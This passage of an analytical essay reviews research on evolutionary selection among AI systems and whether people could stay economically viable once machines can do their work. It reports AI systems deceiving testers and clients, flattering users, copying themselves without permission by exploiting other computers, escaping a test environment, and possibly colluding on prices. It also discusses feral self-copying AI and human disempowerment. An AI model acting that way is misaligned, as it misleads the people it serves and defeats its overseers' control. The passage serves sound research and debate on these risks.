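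A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also take seriously the worry that companies might produce dangerous systems that none of them wants. They answer that competition made flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also cite nuclear power, where safety standards rose over the decades.

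The comparison with airlines is weaker than it looks, because passengers obviously want the plane not to crash. Someone who buys an AI system to trade shares or write advertisements may profit from the harm it does to strangers, so her choices will not make the system safer for them. Regulation would have to prevent most of this harm, as it has with nuclear power. Boudry and Friederich concede that regulation is harder for AI, because it has so many uses and its makers understand so poorly how it works.

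Boudry and Friederich make their largest concession about feral AI systems, which copy themselves without human supervision. If such systems also varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would expect the systems to evolve a drive to survive and to resist being switched off. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger to human societies. They doubt, though, that very intelligent systems would remain subject to blind selection for long, since such systems could plan their own development. That ability may not protect people much, because competition eliminates many companies even when their managers plan carefully. A machine that designs its own successors would not depend on blind mutation, but it could still lose to a rival that spends less on people.

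### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, about evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

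Computer scientists have used selective breeding since the 1960s in genetic algorithms, which vary candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best and repeat. An experiment called Tierra is closer to an ecosystem, because its small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners. Parasites evolved in Tierra, followed by parasites of those parasites, but all of them stayed inside a sealed environment.

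Szathmáry is known for his work with John Maynard Smith on major transitions in evolution, in which things that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger individual, as when single cells became animals and plants. He warned that evolvable AI might be another such transition and might replace or at least dominate people, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Domination is very different from replacement, since a major transition can disempower its participants without killing them. The bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, lost their independence more than a billion years ago, but their descendants are still extremely numerous.

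The three scientists think that breeding AI is less safe than breeding animals. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for large ears, and neither trait helps the organism escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which is what lets people control cows. Harm does not require intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. Imperfect control may make matters worse. If an antibiotic kills all but the most resistant bacteria, the next generation descends from the survivors. Attempts to delete self-copying AI systems would similarly leave behind those that are best at avoiding deletion. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert some that people need to live.

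Boudry answered in a letter to PNAS and in three essays. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he agrees that the debate about AI has focused too much on the moment when machines match human intelligence. But he does not think the danger is close. The three scientists had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. The machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether that version works better. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. He also notes that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. However, a chess program can act only on the board, while companies now sell AI agents that send emails and write software.

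Much of the exchange concerns who counts as a breeder. The three scientists argue that when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, thousands of people can copy and alter it. The developer may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may then select for holding attention and a criminal for evading filters. Boudry replies that thousands of breeders are still breeders. Medieval farmers created crop varieties without a central plan, and dog owners with different tastes produced very different dogs. If a criminal breeds a harmful system, he argues, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions and not from blind selection. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI will become selfish by itself, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the criminal's victims.

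The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a language model that lies or threatens blackmail in a test is usually continuing a kind of story common in its training data. He adds in *What Does AI Want?* that a moth whose wings mimic something else gains offspring from the deception, whereas a model in use gains nothing from lying, because its future copies do not depend on whether the lie succeeds. But they may depend on it during testing. If a developer keeps the versions that pass an honesty test, and some pass by recognising the test, the developer is unintentionally selecting for deception. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. That is true of deliberate hiding, but selection can also produce deception without a motive, as it did in the moth's wings.

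*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) also argues that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this but observes that all breeders worked that way until recently, since nobody knew what a gene was. They also made mistakes, and some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. A grower who discovers this can stop planting the potato, so the comparison is reassuring only if people can also withdraw a bad AI system.

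### Who controls reproduction, and for how long

Everyone in this dispute thinks that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing such systems. They disagree about who controls the reproduction of AI systems and how long that control will last. Boudry holds that people have had complete control so far. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in one experiment did so without permission, by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but think they could start an evolutionary process.

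Lewontin's conditions require more than copying. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking for five properties to judge whether a system can "become a lineage": it can start new copies of itself; changes to its memory, tools or instructions persist in those copies; it has ways of producing such changes; something rewards some variants over others; and it can reach outside resources such as cloud servers. An agent that rents a server with its own earnings, installs a copy there and rewrites the copy's instructions would have all five. A chatbot that an engineer installs on a second server would lack at least the first.

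By the same test, AI agents can escape without starting to evolve. A reader of Boudry's essay objected that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that people can lose control of what their systems do. But to become feral in the biological sense, the agents would also have had to leave altered copies that kept reproducing after people tried to remove them.

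Control has to hold everywhere and for as long as the technology exists. Suppose a hundred organisations run systems that could copy themselves, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of permanently losing control of a lineage. If the risks are independent, the chance that all of them keep control for seven years is 0.999^700, or just under half. This is why Müller and his co-authors want complete central control over AI reproduction. Boudry himself finds it plausible that some systems will eventually go feral, through accident or malice, and that nobody will be able to remove them all.

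Boudry does not expect feral AI systems to end the world. Computer viruses have fought antivirus software for decades without causing a lasting catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Domesticated AI systems could also help to hunt the feral ones. These precedents are only partly reassuring. Boudry and Friederich had listed most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they do not mutate. Parasites usually spare their hosts' species because they would starve without it, but feral AI systems would depend on people only until machines could run the power stations. Boudry acknowledges that human hunters drove large animals to extinction, but he thinks this exception doesn't apply because feral AI systems would have to face benign ones as well as people.

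Permanent human control of AI systems would not refute the selection argument, because the argument does not require machines to rebel. The mining company chooses and copies the drone that replaces Kaczynski's surveyor, and can switch it off at any time, but the surveyor still loses her job. Companies select machines that are useful to them, and most people do not own the companies making these choices.

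## Whether selection rewards being useful to people

Whether selection among AI systems helps people depends on whom a system has to serve to spread. It may have to serve its buyer, who pays to use it, its owner, who built it and sells access, or the public, meaning everyone else it affects. It may also spread without serving anyone, because it is hard to remove. The interests of buyers, owners and the public often coincide. A tax program that fills in returns correctly saves its buyer money, brings its owner repeat business and spares the tax office work. It spreads because satisfied buyers recommend it.

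What selection rewards can differ from what is useful to people, for example when a woman asks a chatbot who was right in a quarrel with her brother. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live study of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy made participants more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on the rating scale. It also made them half a point more likely to use the chatbot again and half a point less willing to repair the conflict. They rated the sycophantic answers as better. In the woman's case, the chatbot's owner would gain a returning customer and her brother would get no apology. She would be pleased with the advice, though following it might leave her worse off. If the developer then trained the next version on users' ratings, that version would flatter people too.

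### Selected to please users

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that people have little reason to fear selfish AI. Organisms die unless they constantly rebuild themselves from food and energy, so natural selection has given them drives to find resources, avoid danger and treat others as rivals. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, but when a data centre loses power, technicians restore it without any help from the language model running there. The model's goals come from its users, and people keep the technologies that satisfy them. Developers have partly automated this selection by having people rate a model's answers and then training the model to favour the kinds of answer that get high ratings. Heylighen concludes that this makes AI the opposite of selfish.

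Heylighen adds that language models absorb human values from the texts they learn from. If asked to design a factory that makes as many paperclips as possible, he says, a model would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in those texts makes that a plausible next step.

Selection for pleasing users creates a different problem, which Heylighen also describes. A submissive chatbot may agree with someone's delusions and encourage them. Heylighen cites reports of users who became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves, after such conversations. Some users also want help making a bomb or writing a blackmail note. Even a well-meaning request can hurt a third party, such as when an assistant tries to save its user's job by looking for incriminating material about his boss. Heylighen's remedy is to train models to refuse to do such things, and he expects this training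 to become more reliable.

His account fits most chatbots on sale today, and it agrees with Boudry and Friederich's view that people have domesticated AI. But it covers only what users want. If an insurance company uses an AI system to look for reasons to reject claims, the system satisfies the company, which is its user, and not the policyholders.

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a population of AI agents when only the payment rule changes. Each population had 20 agents, all running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), without a calculator.

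Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, it paid no fines but was charged one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation, and started a new agent with the result. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not work out a strategy.

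To break even, an agent needed to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market, or to write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. The starting populations were so far from these targets that an agent with average performance would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either market. The table gives averages over ten runs of each market and of a neutral condition without payments.

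| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though errors earned nothing extra. Claude solves such problems by writing out its working, so an agent that writes less usually calculates worse. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Surviving prompts in the token market included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, the entire final population came from one lineage. The researchers had set the criteria themselves, as breeders do, but they still ended up with agents that used few tokens and were nearly always wrong.

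Selection may not have caused all of these changes. If Claude tends to make prompts longer and more careful when it rewrites them, accuracy will rise whichever agents survive. This tendency belongs to the second part of the Price equation, the change between parent and offspring. The neutral condition measures it. In each round of that condition, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out a bias in the rewriting.

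Such a bias may explain part of the rise to 94%, although the accuracy market ended significantly above the neutral condition. It could also explain why agents in the accuracy market wrote more, since their final token use was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection, because any bias in the rewriting seems to have worked against that fall.

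The experiment leaves out customers who can react to bad work. In the token market, agents kept earning 100 units per answer even when nine answers in ten were wrong. A shopkeeper who bought invoice calculations with that many errors would soon find another supplier. She might take much longer to notice errors in market forecasts or legal summaries, which are harder to check than arithmetic. Pilgrim and colleagues also used only one model and did not test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, as many real markets in effect do. They present the experiment as a demonstration that AI agents can evolve this way, and it gives little idea of how fast agents would do so outside a laboratory.

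### Persuading audiences and clients

Customers often have to choose a product before they can check it, so a seller may gain more from a better description than from a better product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

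The training made the models slightly more persuasive. With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% of the time. The models also made more false claims, although they were instructed to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In one pitch, a model claimed a case for a sports watch was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though the posts became more popular.

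The effect is smaller than the headline numbers make it look. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189%, but about 95% of its posts contained none. The paper's abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22% rise in election disinformation that came from Qwen. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not increase on average.

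Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But El and Zou did not test what customers do after a purchase. Someone who expected silicone might return the watch case and leave a bad review. They acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts in a way that the simulated ones did not. They also point out that such falsehoods usually harm the public, while the company using the model pays only if it is legally liable. For example, a false post about a bombing misleads everyone who reads it, most of whom never bought anything they could return.

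*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found far more deception among AI agents bidding for contracts. In each of its 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a client. In one, the client wanted an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could build it for $3,500 but needed 21 days, and the other could finish in 10 days but charged at least $6,500, so neither could honestly promise what the client wanted. A language model played the client and saw only what the bidders wrote, and an auditor compared their claims with the facts.

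After a contest, an agent could review what happened and rewrite its own instructions once. GPT-5's win rate then rose from 6% to 48%, even when its instructions did not mention deception. The share of its statements that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. But before any revision, all six models in the study made false claims in at least 84% of contests, so competition mostly strengthened an existing tendency. The win rates are also hard to interpret because the client was supposed to choose one of the two bidders, yet no model won more than 12% of the baseline contests in either position.

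Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. Their experiment cannot show this, because it had no population and allowed only one revision. Agents could also win when the researchers told them to avoid lying. With that advice, Gemini won every contest in a smaller set of ten scenarios, but it made more false claims per contest than it did without the advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The study therefore does not show how well a truthful bidder would do. They acknowledge that their simulation may not capture the long-term effects of reputation. Those effects would matter a great deal to a web developer who promised a shop in 14 days and delivered it in 21.

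### Cooperation across generations

In an earlier experiment, described in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave each of 12 agents 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of the agents decided how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. The agents all ended up with more if everyone gave generously, but each could do better in the short run by keeping its resources and accepting gifts. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from being generous only through its reputation. Donors saw how much their partner had given in the previous round and how the agent who received that gift had behaved before.

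After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Cooperation increased in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. Small differences at the start may have mattered. In the three Claude runs where cooperation increased, first-generation agents gave away at least 50% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

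In another version, agents could spend some of their own resources to destroy some of their partner's. This option helped the Claude agents cooperate, but the Gemini agents punished one another in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

Developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking has little bearing on current systems. The more interesting result is that the same rule, survival of the richer half, led to generosity in some populations and stinginess in others. But selection may not fully explain this. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the experiment had no neutral condition, so new agents may have tended to write more generous strategies than the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes noticed signs of this with Claude.

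The agents were also generous only to one another. Agents that cooperate well can still harm people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents working for different companies might cooperate to manipulate prices, in which case the companies' customers would pay more.

### Who does the paying

Selection in these experiments tends to favour whatever the rules reward. This supports Heylighen's argument where buyers pay for what they need and can check that they got it. If buyers cannot check, selection may favour whatever looks best or costs least.

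None of the experiments tests whether AI and people would compete for the resources people need to live. The currency in the arithmetic market could not buy food, land or electricity, and an agent's success did not leave anyone hungry. To test the selection argument, researchers would have to model people and machines that depend on the same limited resources, and see whether whoever controlled those resources kept supporting the people.

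The customers, voters and clients in these experiments also stood in for people, which may become less realistic. El and Zou think AI assistants may do more of people's shopping, so that one model writes a product description and another reads it. An assistant that spends its user's money still has some reason to serve her. But if companies run by AI came to hold most of the money, selection would favour whatever was useful to those companies. People can influence selection through what they buy only while they have money, and most of them get it from wages.

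## Whether people could still earn their keep

Most people live on wages, so nearly everyone is threatened if premise 2 is right and machines will give better value for their upkeep than people do. Two centuries of automation seem to count against this premise. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. As machines and factories multiplied, labour became the bottleneck, and employers bid up wages. A weaver made far more cloth with a power loom than with a hand loom, and the power loom still needed a weaver to run it.

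Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do all the work people can do. It could reverse this process, because adding labour would then be as easy as adding looms.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

A common reply is that people would always find work because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than anyone else would. They can have one even if they are worse at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 10 contracts or check 100 invoices, while a clerk can draft one contract or check 50 invoices. The machine is better at both jobs, but checking an invoice takes it as long as drafting a tenth of a contract, while it takes the clerk only as long as drafting a fiftieth. Total output is therefore highest if she checks invoices and the machine spends more of its time on contracts.

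The machine could check her 50 invoices in half an hour, so nobody will pay her more for an hour's work than half an hour of machine time costs. If an hour of machine time costs $1, she earns at most 50 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is something useful for people to do at some wage, but that wage could be too low to buy enough food, as Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI.

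Suppose a machine that costs 2 a day can do a person's whole job. Her wage cannot exceed 2, and if her upkeep is 5, she is 3 short. If she also receives 4 a day from savings, she has 6 and can live. Now suppose that machines need so much land and energy that food and heating become dearer, and her upkeep rises to 12. She still has 6, which no longer keeps her alive. In general, a person can support herself if

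*w* + *c* ≥ *u*,

where *w* is her wage, *c* her income from property and *u* her upkeep.

Cheap machines also help her in some ways. If they grow food and build houses cheaply enough to lower her upkeep to 1.50, she can live on a wage of 2 without savings. The kind of property she owns matters too. If her 4 a day is rent from a field, and rents triple when food becomes scarce, she gets 12 from the field and 2 from her job, which covers even an upkeep of 12. Premise 2 is only about *w*, so it could be true of everyone on Earth without anybody starving.

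### What happened to working horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their central role in production, just as horses had lost theirs on farms when tractors arrived. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) quotes him and notes that horses and people had lived in symbiosis for centuries before tractors.

The United States had over 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and just over 3 million in 1960, according to Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*. Horses peaked at 21.4 million in 1915, according to the blog post *1938* (2013), and mules at nearly 6 million in 1925, according to HistoryNet. In January 1939 the average farm horse was worth $84.40, a fifth less than in 1910–14.

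Much of the decline came from farmers breeding fewer horses. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from the 1920s, reported that only about half as many colts were born in 1924 as in 1918, and that 43% of farm horses were at least ten years old and only 11% were under four. If horses live for about twenty years and their numbers are steady, about 20% should be under four. According to a circular from the Missouri Agricultural Experiment Station, a horse needs about four years to reach working age, so the number of working horses keeps rising for a while after farmers start to breed fewer.

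Owners also sent many surplus animals to slaughter, and some ended up in canned dog food. These figures do not show how many were slaughtered, but the decline did not require much killing. If the number of foals falls by 5% a year for long enough, the whole herd shrinks by 5% a year, even if every horse dies of old age. At that rate, 25 million animals become 3.2 million in 40 years.

The economic history *Reshaping the Landscape* treats the spread of the tractor as a problem of replacing capital, which helps explain why horses and tractors worked side by side for so long. A farmer who had already paid for a healthy young team had a reason to keep it until it wore out, and then he did not buy another. Tractors could replace horses this way without anyone disliking horses or any law abolishing them.

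The case shows that a population can collapse when its work is worth less than its feed. But horses owned nothing, so *c* was zero, and they lived on whatever their owners chose to give them. People who own farms or machines could live on the income from them even if their own work were no longer needed, and people can also vote for pensions. Farmers also controlled how many foals were born. Employers do not decide how many children people have, so a fall in the demand for labour would not reduce human births as directly.

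Horse numbers eventually recovered somewhat. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* dates the low point to the 1970s and describes a slow rebound since. Most American horses today are kept for riding, sport and company. That is also a kind of usefulness, but it lasts only as long as owners enjoy their horses and can afford to keep them.

### Wages when machines can do everything

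In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages might change as machines take over more tasks. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises every year. The tasks complement one another, as baking and delivery do for a bakery, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

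Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work still left to people. It also pushes people out of the automated tasks and into the remaining ones, where they compete with one another. Investment in more machines and factories pulls wages up again, because it makes human labour scarce by comparison. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

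| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None left after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None left after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear early, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

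In this model, automation does lasting damage to wages only if it is very fast. The paper assumes that some tasks always remain beyond machines. With its parameter values, wages rise forever as long as the share of those tasks shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they rise fastest when it shrinks by 9% a year. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse.

The same values imply that the wage falls by almost two thirds, from about 1.40 to 0.50. In the AGI scenarios it then stays there while output grows by 18% a year. But a falling wage doesn't make anyone go hungry in this model, because the model leaves out people's upkeep and has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. That household gets steadily richer even as its wage falls. Working out who could still buy food would require a model that separates people who own machines from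 people who don't.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more comforting result. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which is necessary for economic growth, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which is not. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to people. For either kind of work, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

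In a world with AGI, the share of income that goes to labour would shrink towards zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second, while a human brain may perform up to 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of all computation. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that with AGI nobody would miss them.

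Yet total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to an island without AGI and produced everything as before. They would earn what they used to earn. If the AGI economy paid them less than that, they would produce more on the island than the economy lost when they left, so a competitive market would already have moved them. Particular workers can still lose, because the result applies only to total wages. Machines take over tasks gradually if computing power is scarce, which gives people time to move to other work. But if computing power is plentiful and software is the bottleneck, a translator's wage, for example, could drop suddenly once the software improves.

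The two models reach different conclusions because they differ on what the islanders must take with them. In Restrepo's model, workers before AGI need only their skills, while in Korinek and Suh's they also need tractors and factories, whose owners can charge more for them in an economy full of intelligent machines. The islanders would have to pay that higher price, so they could no longer match their old wages. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other finite resources, although AGI might expand the supply of land and energy.

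### Land, food and the limits of technology

Barnett's pessimism rests on such resources. In his model, output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*:

*Y* = *A* *Lᵃ* *Kᵇ* *Wᶜ*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

Here *L* includes every machine that can do a person's job. Investors can add machines and factories but not land. Suppose labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, and rent on land makes up 10% of all income (*c* = 0.1). The wage is multiplied by 1000^−0.1, so it falls only by about half. But the rent on a hectare is multiplied by 1000^0.9, or about 500, so a day's wage rents only a thousandth as much land as before.

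Technology would help with this problem if it produced more food from each hectare, or food that needed hardly any land. If people could grow a thousand times as much food per hectare, a day's wage would buy as much to eat as it did before. A general improvement in technology, meaning a higher *A*, would not solve the problem, because it would raise wages and rents by the same percentage. Survival depends on how much land and energy a person needs, and how fast technology can reduce those needs.

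Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for years, perhaps long after AGI arrives, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which he considers physically impossible. When progress slows, he expects more machines to mean lower wages. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that by 2045 wages will have fallen below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

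Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth often pushed wages down to bare survival. If wages fell further, people died, workers became scarce and wages recovered. Barnett argues that AGI would remove this floor. If machines can replace the workers who die, labour does not become scarce, and wages can keep falling until they reach the cost of running a machine. Like Kaczynski, he expects that cost to be less than a person needs to live on.

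### Scarce computing power

Wages could stay high as long as machines that can do people's work are scarce. If a set of chips earns $500 a day designing drugs, its owner will not use it to replace a clerk who costs $200 a day, even if it could do her work perfectly. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second. At 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second per brain, that is enough for only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so most human work would be safe for a long time.

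However, an AI system may need less computation than a brain to do the same job. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open models. These agents cannot replace workers in most jobs, and they cannot lift a patient or repair a roof. But if they became good enough to replace office workers, a shortage of chips would probably not protect those workers for long.

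AI is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $100 now would cost less than $8 in a year. Benchmarks are easier to automate than jobs, so AI that could replace a clerk will not necessarily get cheaper as quickly.

Korinek and Suh consider the case in which a sudden advance makes many tasks automatable before anyone has built the chips to do them. People keep doing those tasks at first, but their wages fall as chips arrive to compete with them. Once machines have taken over the tasks completely, more chips raise wages in the remaining jobs, if any remain. Chips earn unusually high returns until investors have built enough of them, and then earn no more than other capital. The shortage of chips gives people time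 before machines fully replace them in these tasks, and Korinek and Suh think it could last a long time.

### Paying for a person

Some customers may want a human to do the work even if a machine could do it better. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss the "relational sector", services that people value because another person provides them. Korinek and Suh call such occupations nostalgic jobs and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, wages keep growing even after machines can do everything, provided there are enough of these jobs.

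Restrepo doubts that people strongly prefer human workers. He imagines a system that is as good as the best therapists in the world, has complete knowledge of its patient and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human therapist. Few parents would refuse their sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh also suggest that a robot priest could make small mistakes on purpose so that nobody realises it is a robot. But people still pay to watch human runners, even though cars are faster.

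Even if customers strongly prefer human service, they must be able to pay for it. A hairdresser and a music teacher can buy each other's services, but both also need food. Some of their money has to go to whoever owns the farmland, and they will get it back only if the landowner also wants haircuts or music lessons. That is likely if people own the farmland. If machines or companies without human customers own it, people could be busy serving one another and still go hungry.

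A government could also reserve jobs for people by law. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a planner who wants the fastest possible wage growth leaves automation alone for 14 years and then slows it down, and wages rise instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost 100% of what it could have produced. A single country that chose this would fall far behind its rivals, which makes Kaczynski's premise 5 relevant again.

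### Hybrids and uploaded minds

Some technologists expect people to remain competitive by becoming human-machine hybrids or uploading their minds into computers. Kaczynski doubts that an uploaded copy could ever be accurate enough to count as the same mind.

Kaczynski replies that a hybrid will keep its human part only while that part earns more than it costs to keep alive. Suppose an engineer's brain adds $3 a day to what her implants could earn without it, and costs $5 a day to keep alive. A company would save $2 a day by using the implants alone. Even if some living tissue remained useful, Kaczynski thinks the survivor would be nothing like a human being, because competition would strip it of love, compassion, the appreciation of beauty and the desire for freedom, which would get in the way of work.

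Uploaded minds wouldn't need food, but they would need computing power. If running a copy of an accountant's brain takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, and an accounting program needs a thousandth of that, the copy would cost more to run. The uploaded accountant could cut her costs by deleting whatever she doesn't need for accounting, such as her childhood memories. Bostrom describes minds that similarly give up parts of themselves by paying others to do their thinking.

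Kaczynski assumes that an organisation decides which parts of a hybrid to keep. But an engineer who owns her implants and has enough income from property can keep her brain even if it loses her 2 a day, just as people today keep gardens that cost more than the vegetables are worth. Merging with machines could raise her wage for a time, but she would still need property once her brain cost more than it earned.

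Human enhancement could also make life harder for everyone else. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, describes a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which the richest people enhance themselves first. They would in effect become a separate species, far more productive than other people, and command a growing share of scarce resources. Ordinary people could then fall below subsistence even if no machine acted on its own behalf.

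### Who owns the land and the machines

Ownership is central to an earlier model in Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. It treats people and machines alike. Both use up resources, both supply labour, and the numbers of both grow or shrink depending on how much they receive. With land fixed at *T*, output is

*Y* = *Tᵅ*(*AₕLₕ* + *AₘLₘ*)¹⁻ᵅ,

where *Lₕ* and *Lₘ* are the numbers of people and machines, and *Aₕ* and *Aₘ* their productivity. Suppose that land receives half of all income and that a machine can do the same work as a person for a tenth of the upkeep. If *T*, *Aₕ*, *Aₘ* and a person's upkeep are all 1, the largest population that can support itself on the land depends on who receives the rent:

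| | No machines | People receive the rent | Machines receive the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Machines | 0 | 22 | 100 |
| Human wage as a share of upkeep | 50% | 10% | 5% |

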